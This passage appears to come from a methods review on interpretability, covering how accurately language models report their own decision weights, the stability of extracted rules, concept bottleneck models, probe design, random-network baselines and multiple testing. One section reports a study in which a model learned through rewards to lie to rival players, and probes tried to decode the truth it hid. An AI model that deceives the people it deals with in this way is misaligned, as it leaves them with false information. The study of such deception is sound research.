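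When a decision involves weighing several attributes instead of applying a strict rule, researchers compare the weights a model reports with weights they infer from its choices. In the experiment with randomly generated weights mentioned earlier, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary agents, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each agent weighed five attributes, and the weights never appeared in the training data. They then gave the models new choices and inferred the weights in use by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The inferred weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87.

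In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. These reports correlated with the inferred weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the models scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a flat cannot explain the result. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, so someone who relied on a single report could easily be wrong about which attribute mattered most.

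After Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on accurate reports for half the agents, the models' reports for the other half became more accurate, with correlations rising to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for preferences that the fine-tuning had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The highest correlation the researchers know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

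But a model that makes good decisions may still report its rules inaccurately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, the model that scored 0.82 on decisions and 0.25 on reports reached 0.92 and 0.83 after further training on decisions alone, so its reports became accurate long after its decisions had. Smaller models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to decide about as well, yet their reports correlated negatively with their own choices, and the researchers don't know why. The accuracy of self-reports therefore has to be measured for the particular model and stage of training that a claim is about.

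The next experiment examined preferences that nobody had instilled. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models from four families to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated on four attributes, and to name the attribute that mattered most. They fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others. The regressions predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute they identified as most important matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time.

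Guessing among four attributes would match 25% of the time, or more if the guesser considered only attributes that favoured the chosen option. Agreement ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano choosing software to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with extra reasoning. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging. The regression mispredicted about a fifth of the choices, so some mismatches may be its errors rather than the models'. Freedman and Toni therefore treat the regression as a reconstruction of how the models decide, without assuming it is correct.

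The errors in self-reports can also be systematic. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compares the reasons models gave for choosing hotels with each attribute's measured influence on their choices. The two rankings of attributes agreed fairly well, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.85. However, a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the influence but appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. Brand accounted for only 2.0% of the influence but appeared in up to 55% of one model's reasons. A hotel manager would expect brand to matter but not list position, so an expert looking for familiar concepts would have focused on the less influential attribute. Agreement was weaker in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025), where Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking of the features it used had a correlation of only 0.25 with its measured reliance on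 them.

Singh and colleagues warn that even an accurate report may draw on stored self-knowledge rather than the decision process. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* distinguishes accurate reports from *grounded* ones, which arise from the process they describe. The paper builds 32 pairs of models that decide equally well but differ in the accuracy of their reports, and scores how much each trained component contributes to deciding and to reporting. The two sets of scores had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, which suggests that accurate reporters tend to use the same components for both tasks. The groups overlapped, though, so the measure cannot establish that an individual model's reports are grounded, and it has not been shown to work on models deliberately trained to give false explanations.

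### Many accurate rules, many names

A rule can pass all these checks and still be absent when researchers repeat the analysis. To measure *stability*, they randomly resample the data, usually with replacement, rerun the analysis and count how often each rule reappears. They should compare both the wording of the rules and the inputs they apply to, because changing a cut-off from 100 to 97 may make no practical difference, while replacing one feature with another could change the concept an expert sees.

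Rules that change between runs can mean different things, depending on which step researchers repeat. If they rerun only the extraction on the same network and the rules change, at least some of the differences come from the extraction method. If they retrain the network, each new network may work differently, because many models can perform equally well while reaching their predictions for different reasons. This is called the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event.

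Suppose 200 out of 1,000 surgical patients develop complications. Three rules each fire on 200 patients, and each is right about 150 of them:

| Predict a complication if | Correct predictions | Likely name |
|---|---|---|
| C-reactive protein is above 100 mg/L | 900 of 1,000 | Inflammation |
| Albumin, a blood protein, is below 30 g/L | 900 of 1,000 | Malnutrition |
| The operation lasted over four hours | 900 of 1,000 | Surgical difficulty |

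An algorithm that keeps only the most accurate rule would choose among these rules almost arbitrarily. If the data were redrawn, each rule might be the most accurate about a third of the time, depending on the sample. One team could train a model and publish a paper on inflammation, while another team with the same records published one on malnutrition. Both teams could be right about their own models, but neither could conclude that models trained on these records generally learn its concept. Accuracy also wouldn't give a reason to prefer either account of the patients.

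The CFIRE study is unusual in testing its method on many equally good models. Müller, Toborek and colleagues trained 700 neural networks, 50 on each of 14 datasets. CFIRE first uses a *local explainer*, a method that scores the importance of each feature for one prediction, to identify which features mattered for each input. It then finds groups of features that often matter together, draws boxes around the inputs for which they did, and selects a small number of boxes that cover the inputs. Each box becomes a rule, such as "recency between 1 and 4, and amount between 1,250 and 8,500".

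Müller and colleagues describe CFIRE as robust to the Rashomon effect, by which they mean that it explained the 50 networks for a task about equally well, not that it found the same rules each time. The standard deviation of F1 was usually no more than 0.05, and CFIRE failed to produce adequate rules for only 13 of the 700 networks. On the credit dataset, the number of rules averaged 14 with a standard deviation of almost 11. The researchers reasonably interpret this variation as CFIRE adapting to the individual network.

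Different rules can also come from a single network. For one that predicted whether people would donate blood, CFIRE produced two rule sets using two local explainers:

| Local explainer | Predict "will not donate" if | Predict "will donate" if | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Amount is 250–4,250 | Recency is 1–4 and amount is 1,250–8,500 | 0.899 |
| Integrated Gradients | Recency is 0–23 and time is 2–98 | Amount is 4,625–8,500 | 0.895 |

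Recency is the time since the last donation, amount is the total volume of blood given, and time is how long ago the person first donated. The LIME rules suggest that the network predicts a donation when someone has given recently, while the other set suggests that it uses total volume alone. The two sets share no features in their rules for people who will not donate. A difference of 0.004 in F1 is too small to justify choosing one set over the other. Retraining can't explain the disagreement here, because both sets describe the same network.

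There was also no generally best explainer. CFIRE could explain 696 of the networks with at least one of three local explainers, but for only 120 of these networks, one explainer gave the best results on all four measures: size, coverage, precision and F1. The choice of explainer is one of several analytic choices that can change which concept a researcher names. The sensible response is to look for inputs on which the two rule sets disagree and see which one the network follows.

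### Building the concepts into the model

Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty by making a model compute named concepts first and base its output on them. The best-known design is the *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. One part of the model converts an input, such as a knee X-ray, into concept scores, such as the extent of bone spurs. Another part computes the output from those scores alone. The X-ray can therefore influence the output only through the scores, and a doctor who disagrees with a score can correct it and see what the model then predicts.

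The design guarantees that predictions pass through the concept scores, but not that the scores contain only what their names suggest. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* with models that graded arthritis from X-rays using one concept at a time. They compared each model with an "oracle" that received the true value of the same concept. If the score carried only the concept, a model that estimated the concept should not do much better than the oracle.

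For one concept, the oracle's typical error was 0.80 grades, while a model whose two parts were trained together had an error of only 0.44. That model's concept score must have carried other information about the arthritis, which researchers call *leakage*. Leakage is possible because a doctor records a concept in a few grades, while a network's score can take any value in between. A model might score bone spurs at 2.1 in a mild case of arthritis and 2.4 in a severe one, and a doctor would read both as grade 2.

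Training the parts separately removes the incentive. The first part is trained only to predict the concepts, without access to the final grade, and the second is trained on the true concepts. The error for the same concept was then 0.79, close to the oracle's. For another concept, the separately trained model's error was still slightly lower than the oracle's, 0.65 against 0.70, perhaps because an estimated score also reflects other signs of severity that accompany the concept. With all ten concepts available, the error was only slightly higher with separate training than with joint training, 0.44 against 0.42. Margeloiu and colleagues therefore recommend separate training, and anyone who has true concept labels can use their comparison with an oracle as a simple test for leakage.

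A short list of concepts is unlikely to be enough for a language model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with a library of over 33,000 concepts. The model adds up the contributions of its concepts when scoring each possible next word, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each one contributed. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Because no list covers everything, the model can also use information that has no named concept. An explanation based only on named concepts is incomplete to the extent that this other information affects the score. Calculating a concept's contribution exactly also does not show that its label is correct.

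Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, define the general goal as *explanatory alignment*: an explanation should directly underlie the prediction, and not be a justification produced alongside or after it. They require the model to compute the explanation first and then combine it with understandable features in a simple operation. Their own networks use the formula

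y = a + Σ πᵢ(x) × zᵢ

where a is a constant, the zᵢ are features a person can understand, such as pixels, and the πᵢ(x) are weights that a neural network chooses afresh for each input. The weights are the explanation, and they are aligned because the model really does multiply and add them to get its answer.

Lobet and Chiaromonte point out that an aligned explanation may still be a poor one. A model that recognises cats might wrongly rely on the litter box, and the explanation would accurately show this. There is also a gap similar to leakage. In a surgical model of this kind, the network could give C-reactive protein a large weight for patients in intensive care and almost none for everyone else. Each patient's explanation would mention only the protein and be arithmetically correct, but moving the patient to another ward would change the prediction.

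## Linking rules to concepts with a fixed probe

A rule that passes these checks still has to be linked to a concept. For example, someone has to connect "C-reactive protein above 100 and temperature above 38.5" with "inflammation". That person can usually choose which concepts to try, how to define them and which patients to compare, and can try again if the first result disappoints. A *fixed probe* removes most of this freedom, because researchers settle the inputs, labels, classifier and scoring before they see the results, and then run the test once. The test can show that a rule is associated with a concept, or that a concept can be decoded from a model's activations, but however carefully researchers run it, it can't show that the concept influences the output.

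### The procedure

For the surgical model, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The researchers take the concept and its labels from a source that had nothing to do with the model, such as diagnoses by doctors who never saw its rules. Defining inflammation as "C-reactive protein above 100" would not do, because the rule contains that condition and would match by definition.
2. They choose inputs on which inflammation and its rivals, such as infection, come apart, since a label only distinguishes a concept from the alternatives in the comparison.
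3. They freeze the classifier and the score. A rule needs no training because it either fires or doesn't, so the score could simply be the rate of inflammation where it fires minus the rate elsewhere. For activations, they also fix the layer, the type of probe, its settings and the criterion for ending its training.
4. They choose matched controls and decide by how much the real result must beat them.
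5. They run the test once, on patients who played no part in the earlier steps, and report the result whatever it is.

Lu, Li and Bian (2026), in *Reasoning or Just Prompting?*, did something close to the first step when they probed a chemistry model. They began with 85 structural labels, such as the presence of a particular group of atoms, which a standard chemistry program computes from the molecule. They kept the 30 labels that had at least five positive and five negative examples in every training subset. This criterion does not depend on how well the probe predicts a label, so they could not use it to drop the labels on which the model did badly.

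A poor choice of inputs can reverse a result. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) had language models play a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the true bit from activations in the ally conversations. In those conversations the true bit is also the answer the task requires, so the training data could not distinguish a probe that read the true bit from one that read the required answer.

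Jayabahu then applied the probe to a model that had learned, through rewards, to lie to rivals every time. The probe's AUROC on the rival conversations was 0.006. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random case of 1 above a random case of 0, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every pair is ranked backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was therefore still decodable, perhaps only as a copy of what the prompt had stated, and the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden or erased it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the choice of inputs may not explain the whole improvement.

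### Fixed or refitted?

Researchers often want to compare several models, or one model under different prompts or at different stages of training. They can train a probe once and apply it in every case, or refit it for each one.

Refitting a probe for each condition can create differences that aren't in the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts without changing its weights. Probes refitted for each prompt scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on the rival conversations, while a single probe, trained under another prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on unseen ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Most of the apparent effect of prompting therefore came from retraining the probe. With only the refitted scores, a researcher could have concluded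 that some prompts reversed the model's representation of the truth.

Conversely, a fixed probe overstates the loss of information when that information moves. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model through reinforcement learning on a coding task. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. About half of the apparent loss therefore came from keeping the old probe, although the paper warns that the gap doesn't precisely measure how much information moved.

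The fixed probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on a language model's original activations, but between 0.16 and 0.73 after the researchers adapted the model's prompt to a task. Padding the prompt to the same length lowered the scores similarly. Results also depend on where the probe reads activations. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that after post-training (the further training that turns a base model into an assistant), probes from the base model still worked at the words of the text but worked less well where the model forms its answer.

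*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a way to keep using an old probe as a model continues to train. Old probes stopped working even though the information was still there. The researchers recorded the old and new models' activations for the same inputs and fitted a linear transformation plus a shift to map one set to the other. This restored the old probe's performance in all nine cases. Fitting the map requires no concept labels, so researchers cannot use it to tune the probe towards the concept they hope to find.

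Comparisons should report the fixed probe's score as the main result, alongside the score of a probe refitted by a procedure chosen in advance. If the fixed probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the information has probably moved. If both fail, the information may be gone, or it may be in a form that this type of probe can't detect. If only the refitted scores vary erratically, the refitted probes are the first thing to suspect. Each refitted probe also needs a control refitted in the same way.

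### Control tasks and shuffled labels

A flexible probe can score highly by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a test for this using ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from ELMo's activations. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tag 17. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

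| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large one can also memorise nearly any assignment of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps the probe predict both parts of speech and arbitrarily assigned tags.

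High selectivity only makes one shortcut, memorising words, a less likely explanation for a probe's accuracy, so Barez and colleagues are too generous in treating it as a sign that the activations encode the property. The control task may also be easier or harder than the real task for other reasons. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control task, which therefore rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This probe had the lowest selectivity in the comparison, but the paper's other evidence conflicted with that ranking.

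The remedy is to design the control around the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. In one control, the researchers gave all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. In another, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves any advantage from knowing the position but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

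Shuffling labels across the whole dataset is simpler but weaker. It breaks every connection between inputs and labels, including the shortcuts, so it measures how well a probe can do by overfitting but does not test the shortcuts.

The natural control for a rule is a set of random rules. Suppose the surgical rule fires on 150 of 1,000 patients, and 90% of those 150 have a diagnosis of inflammation, compared with 30% of the other patients, a gap of 60 percentage points. The researchers might generate random two-condition rules that each fire on about 150 patients and find a typical gap of 5 points. But if they require the random rules to pick out abnormal readings, the typical gap might rise to 35 points, since very ill patients have many abnormal readings and often have inflammation too. The second control is more informative because nobody doubted that the surgical rule picked out ill patients.

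When one part of a network learns the rules, researchers can randomise that part alone. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) does this with a model that solves visual puzzles using small learned tables of logical operations. The researchers filled tables of the same size with random entries and froze them. On puzzles unlike those in training, a probe was more accurate at detecting where a rule applied with the learned tables than with the random ones.

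### Removing molecular size from a chemistry probe

Large molecules tend to be heavier, have more rings and differ from small ones in how well they dissolve in fat. A chemistry probe can therefore appear to detect many concepts when it detects only size. Lu and colleagues checked for this in LatentChem, a language model that replaces written reasoning with ten internal vectors. They studied what information about a molecule the average of those vectors contained.

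They measured size by the number of atoms other than hydrogen and by the length of the molecule's text description. Within each training subset, they fitted a model that predicted both the vectors and the property from size, then subtracted those predictions. They trained a linear probe on what remained, added back the size-based prediction of the property, and compared the result with a prediction from size alone. They kept molecules with the same core structure in the same subset, so the probe's success on a test molecule could not come from training on another molecule with that core.

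| Property | Variation explained by size | Size and vectors together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 98.4% | 98.3% | −0.04 points |
| Fat-solubility (logP) | 63.9% | 78.3% | 14.4 points |
| Polar surface area | 81.9% | 90.8% | 8.9 points |
| Number of rings | 47.2% | 86.3% | 39.1 points |

The vectors added nothing to what size already predicted about molecular weight. Without the comparison, molecular weight would have looked like the model's best-represented concept. The result for rings is much stronger, with a 95% interval from 30 to 52 points. The gain for fat-solubility is less certain, with an interval from about 5 to 26 points. The gains for all three remaining properties persisted when Lu and colleagues allowed for curved relationships with size.

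On the structural labels, the probe had an average precision of 0.571. This score rewards ranking molecules with a feature above those without it. Shuffled labels gave about 0.27, and molecular size alone gave 0.342. Comparing only with shuffled labels would have overstated the vectors' contribution by about a third, because some functional groups are more common in large molecules.

Adjusting for a covariate can also remove part of the concept. Molecular weight is almost the same thing as size, so the zero gain shows only that this test can't distinguish the two. The vectors may still contain information about weight. Similarly, if the surgical researchers adjusted for how ill each patient is, they would discard some of the association they were looking for, because inflammation makes people ill. Results with and without the adjustment would be worth reporting, along with a reason for choosing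 each covariate.

Lu and colleagues also probed the model's initial representation of each molecule, before it had generated any of the ten vectors. That representation predicted all the structural measures better than the vectors did, with a gain of 46.7 points for rings and an average precision of 0.712. The vectors contain molecular information, but the results show no sign that the model's internal reasoning made it easier to read.

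### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content. The researchers had tested a huge number of locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

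Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability research has the same problem in a more serious form. They took BERT, a language model, replaced all its weights with random numbers and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. The network had learned nothing about films or sentiment, but a random network still turns different words into different numbers, and the probe can learn which of those numbers go with favourable reviews.

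Their remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and count how often a copy does at least as well as the real one. With B copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

The study used 20 copies, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. If one copy had matched the trained network, the p-value would have been about 0.095. Twenty copies are therefore barely enough for the usual threshold of 0.05, and a researcher who can run more should do so.

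For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did clearly better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised networks. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger test might detect a difference. For parts of speech, the middle layers still did significantly better than the randomised networks. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues used another language model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. For the controls, they kept the model's learned word representations and randomised only the later processing. The trained model's final layers did better than these controls, so the later processing had made location easier to predict than it already was from the names' word representations.

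Of the last two controls, randomising everything tests whether training contributed to the result at all, while keeping the word representations tests whether the later layers added anything to them. Researchers who claim that a particular layer computes a concept therefore need the second control.

Similar problems affect sparse autoencoders. Madsen and colleagues cite work in which random versions matched fully trained ones on standard probing and editing measures. A plausible label for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model learned.

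Méloux and colleagues regard beating a random network as a very low bar. In their view, an explanation is a simplified model that answers certain questions about the network, and researchers should say which questions these are, which explanations they will consider and how they measure error. The best explanation e then minimises the average error

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

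where D measures the difference between two answers. If several explanations achieve the same minimum, the data can't identify one, and the researchers should report the whole set or their uncertainty over it. This is a reasonable demand for someone who names a rule. "Inflammation" and "severe illness" may predict the rule's firing equally well, and beating an untrained network would not favour one over the other.

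### How a probe can improve without new information

*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probe can predict better after researchers add an internal feature, even when that feature contains no new information. Another common argument for a concept can therefore be badly wrong, because it compares probes with and without a feature and concludes from better predictions that the feature contains new information.

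They begin with a small counterexample in which O is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and R is O squared. An event happens with probability 0.73 when O is −1 or 1, and 0.50 when O is 0. O alone doesn't help a logistic regression predict the event, because the regression can only fit a probability that rises or falls steadily with O, and the real pattern is symmetric. Adding R lets the regression recover the true probabilities. But O determines R, so R adds no new information and only presents what is already in O in a form this probe can use.

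Liang and colleagues' main study is about image classifiers that record *routing*, the internal weights and gates that determine how each image passes through the network. Probes that use both routing and the classifier's confidence often predict its mistakes better than probes that use confidence alone. To find out how often such an improvement is spurious, they kept the real confidence and routing values but replaced the record of which answers were correct with labels generated at random by a formula that depended only on confidence. In this setup, which they call an *exact null*, routing could not contain any further information about the labels, so every detected improvement was false.

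Routing appeared to help in 308 of 600 tests when the probe had one hidden layer, but in none when the probe was linear. The cause was early stopping, which the researchers had switched on in a popular software library. The software kept whichever version of the nonlinear probe had the best validation accuracy, but the researchers compared probes by log loss, which also depends on how confident each prediction is. A probe that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 is as accurate as one that gives it 0.99, but its log loss is much worse.

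To isolate the effect of the selection criterion, Liang and colleagues trained each probe once, recorded every version along the way, and compared the versions that each criterion would have chosen. Choosing by accuracy produced 50 false detections in 120 tests, and choosing by log loss produced none. Choosing by accuracy tended to select a version of the confidence-only probe from far too early in training, after 18 rounds on average instead of 56. The selected version of the probe with routing was closer to fully trained, at 37 rounds instead of 42, so it outperformed the confidence-only probe. In a separate implementation that replaced routing with random noise, choosing by accuracy produced 80 false detections in 120 tests, and choosing by log loss again produced none.

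The usual controls did not prevent this. Probes with real routing also appeared to beat probes with shuffled routing in about 16% of the exact-null tests. A matched control helps only if researchers train both probes equally well, so they should also freeze the training criterion and match it to the score they report.

The corrected comparison eliminated false detections, but it could still miss real signals. When Liang and colleagues added a weak but real signal to simulated routing values, the comparison missed it in all 20 attempts in each of two settings. A more elaborate permutation test, which reassigns routing values among images with similar outputs, found the signal 11 times in one setting and 10 in the other. A negative result from the corrected comparison would therefore mean very little without a measurement of how often it detects a known signal.

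Liang and colleagues also examined the models' real mistakes in 22 families of classifiers, using a screen they had specified in advance. To pass, routing had to beat confidence alone, shuffled routing and random noise, each in at least two training runs. No family passed, although a positive control based on the models' outputs passed in all 22. The permutation test found some evidence in five families, and in four of them it held up when the researchers varied the test's assumptions. They leave open whether routing contains new information about mistakes. The audit covers only error prediction in image classifiers, so its false-detection rates may not carry over to probes for domain concepts, but the selection problem could arise in any comparison between probes that train at different speeds.

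### Choosing the features that experts recognise

Researchers rarely have time to examine every rule or feature, so they start with those that have the clearest names. If they then report how well these match expert knowledge, the way they chose them partly explains the match.

*Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) measured how large this *annotation bias* can be. Its main model, Geneformer, is trained on gene activity in individual cells. Kendiukhov used sparse autoencoders to divide the model's activations into features and compared the genes behind each feature with databases of known biology. The study selected 120 features with especially good matches, switched each one off and recorded which later features changed. In 52.4% of these links between features, the two features shared at least one database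 term, such as a biological process. Shuffling the terms among features reduced this to 8.5%, so the model's internal connections seemed to follow known biology closely.

Kendiukhov then repeated the analysis with two random samples of 20 features. Their links shared terms 21.5% and 26.3% of the time. Both rates are still about three times chance, so the model seems to have learned some real biological structure. But the excess over chance was roughly two-thirds smaller than it had first appeared.

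The correction may be incomplete. The random features came from a pool that met a minimum standard of annotation, so a sample of all features might match even less often. They also came only from the first layer, while the selected features came from four layers, so part of the difference could be due to layer depth. Kendiukhov advises researchers to report the random baseline separately whenever they study features chosen for their annotations.

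Selecting well-annotated features also limited which biology the study could find, because those features were mostly about basic processes that all cells need, such as cell division and DNA repair. When Kendiukhov compared the model's connections with an experiment on immune cells, only one of the experiment's 20 genes appeared among the genes behind the selected first-layer features. A team that selects rules because doctors recognise them could similarly miss unfamiliar rules, and those may be the ones in which the model does something doctors would want to know about.

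### How often would a random rule match?

Sometimes the chance rate is so high that a match carries almost no information. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, presents a method that predicts by adding up the contributions of a fairly small set of readable rules. The rules come from decision trees that don't share any of the original variables, which is what "source-disjoint" means. Krishnamoorthy trained 15 models on different, overlapping parts of a heart-disease dataset and examined rules with three or more variables. Every model drew on at least two of three clinical families:

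| Family | Variables |
|---|---|
| Exercise and ischaemia | ST depression (an ECG change) during exercise, slope of the ST segment, exercise-induced chest pain, maximum heart rate, thallium scan |
| Anatomy and symptoms | Type of chest pain, number of narrowed or visible major vessels, thallium scan |
| Baseline risk | Age, resting blood pressure, cholesterol, fasting blood sugar |
| None | Sex, resting ECG |

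The dataset has 13 variables. The thallium scan ("thal" in the data) belongs to two families, so any rule that includes it involves at least two families.

A rule with three variables chosen at random from the 13 touches at least two families about 85% of the time. There are 286 possible choices. A choice touches fewer than two families only if it excludes the thallium scan and every variable is either from the same family or one of the two unassigned variables, sex and resting ECG. The exercise family has four other variables, which makes six with the unassigned ones, and there are 20 ways to choose three from six. The baseline family also gives 20. The anatomy family has only two other variables, so it gives 4. Subtracting these 44 choices leaves 242 that touch at least two families.

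With six random variables, only 2 of the 1,716 possible choices fail, so about 99.9% succeed. With seven or more, none can fail. The heart-disease models averaged about 75 conditions each, so most of them probably used at least seven variables.

Random rules could also produce a match in all 15 models. If each model had one random three-variable rule and the models were independent, all 15 would match about 8% of the time. With six random variables per model, all 15 would match about 98% of the time. Krishnamoorthy also reports that all three families appeared in all 15 models. Six random variables in one model would cover all three families about 81% of the time, and any 11 variables must cover them.

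The rate is high because the dataset's variables were chosen for their importance to cardiologists, so 11 of the 13 belong to a family. A model trained on such data will almost always use recognisable concepts. The same calculation counts less against Krishnamoorthy's breast-cancer models, which all used measures of both the size of cell nuclei and the irregularity of their boundaries. Each group accounts for 9 of the 30 variables. Three variables chosen at random would include both groups about 40% of the time, but six would do so 82% of the time.

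Krishnamoorthy offers the matches as support for the claim that the method discovers meaningful structure, but doesn't report how often such matches would occur by chance. The study also claims that each prediction can be traced exactly to the rules that produced it, which follows from how the models work and doesn't depend on the clinical names. It does not claim that ischaemia or any other clinical concept drives the models' outputs, or that the rules reveal causes of heart disease.

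The combination of chest-pain type, ST depression and thallium scan appeared as a rule in 4 of the study's 15 heart-disease models. Even if each model had ten random three-variable rules, this combination would appear in only about one model in 29. So the method repeatedly finds some of the same rules, though the overlap in training data helps. This is evidence of stability, and it would be just as strong if the variables had no clinical names.

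Counting variable names is a fragile way to link rules with concepts. When Krishnamoorthy refitted one heart-disease model without fasting blood sugar, a rule that had used chest pain, ST depression and the thallium scan changed to include blood pressure, multiplied into the thallium condition. The new rule uses variables from all three families instead of two, but of the patients selected by at least one version, 94% are selected by both. A fixed probe would avoid this problem by using patients instead of variable names. It would take an independent diagnosis of ischaemia for each patient, measure how much more common ischaemia is among those the rule selects, and compare that difference with the result for random rules that select the same number of patients.

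## Reporting every axis so that one good result does not carry the claim

A fixed probe stops researchers from adjusting a test until it succeeds, but not from running many tests and highlighting the one that succeeded. Most studies score a model on several *axes*, such as different concepts, layers or measures of agreement. One good score can then seem to support a much broader claim than it does, because the researchers selected it afterwards, because it raised an average, or because the abstract mentions no other score.

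### One good score among five

Suppose the surgical researchers probe their network's activations for five concepts. They test each probe on 200 unseen patients, half of whom have the condition, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Concept | Accuracy | 95% interval | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malnutrition | 0.52 | 0.45–0.59 | 0.578 |
| Anaemia | 0.49 | 0.42–0.56 | 0.585 |
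| Inflammation | 0.81 | 0.76–0.86 | 0.505 |
| Frailty | 0.51 | 0.44–0.58 | 0.580 |
| Kidney disease | 0.50 | 0.43–0.57 | 0.583 |

The five scores average 0.566, but dropping inflammation lowers the average to 0.505, while dropping any other concept raises it. The network's activations predict inflammation, and these results give no good reason to think they predict the other four conditions. From the average alone, the researchers might report that clinical concepts are decodable from the network. A significance test on the average wouldn't expose this mistake, because guessing would very rarely score that high over 1,000 predictions.

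The researchers might instead report only that a probe detects inflammation with 81% accuracy. This is true, but readers can't tell whether inflammation was the only concept the researchers tried or the best of many, which affects how surprising the result is.

If researchers test 12 unrelated axes at the 5% level and none has a real effect, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The expected number of false successes is 5% of the number of tests, so 60 tests would produce three on average, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) points out. The number of tests has to include any that the researchers ran but left out of the paper.

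The best of many scores also tends to be too high. If the researchers probed for 12 concepts that were not decodable, using 200 patients for each, the highest accuracy would average about 0.56. Testing that concept again on new patients would usually give an accuracy of about 0.50.

### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to name the primary axis in advance, which is a simple form of *preregistration*. Researchers who publish a dated plan naming inflammation as their main test can use the full 5% threshold for it and treat the other concepts as exploratory. But they may choose badly. If inflammation scores 0.50 and frailty 0.81, the main result is negative, and they need new data before they can make a firm claim about frailty.

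If several axes matter equally, researchers can correct for the number of tests. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by that number, so with 12 axes each p-value must be below about 0.0042. This keeps the chance of any false success at or below 5%, even if the axes are related. It also makes real associations easier to miss. A test that would detect a real association 85% of the time without correction would detect it only about 55% of the time after a correction for 12 tests.

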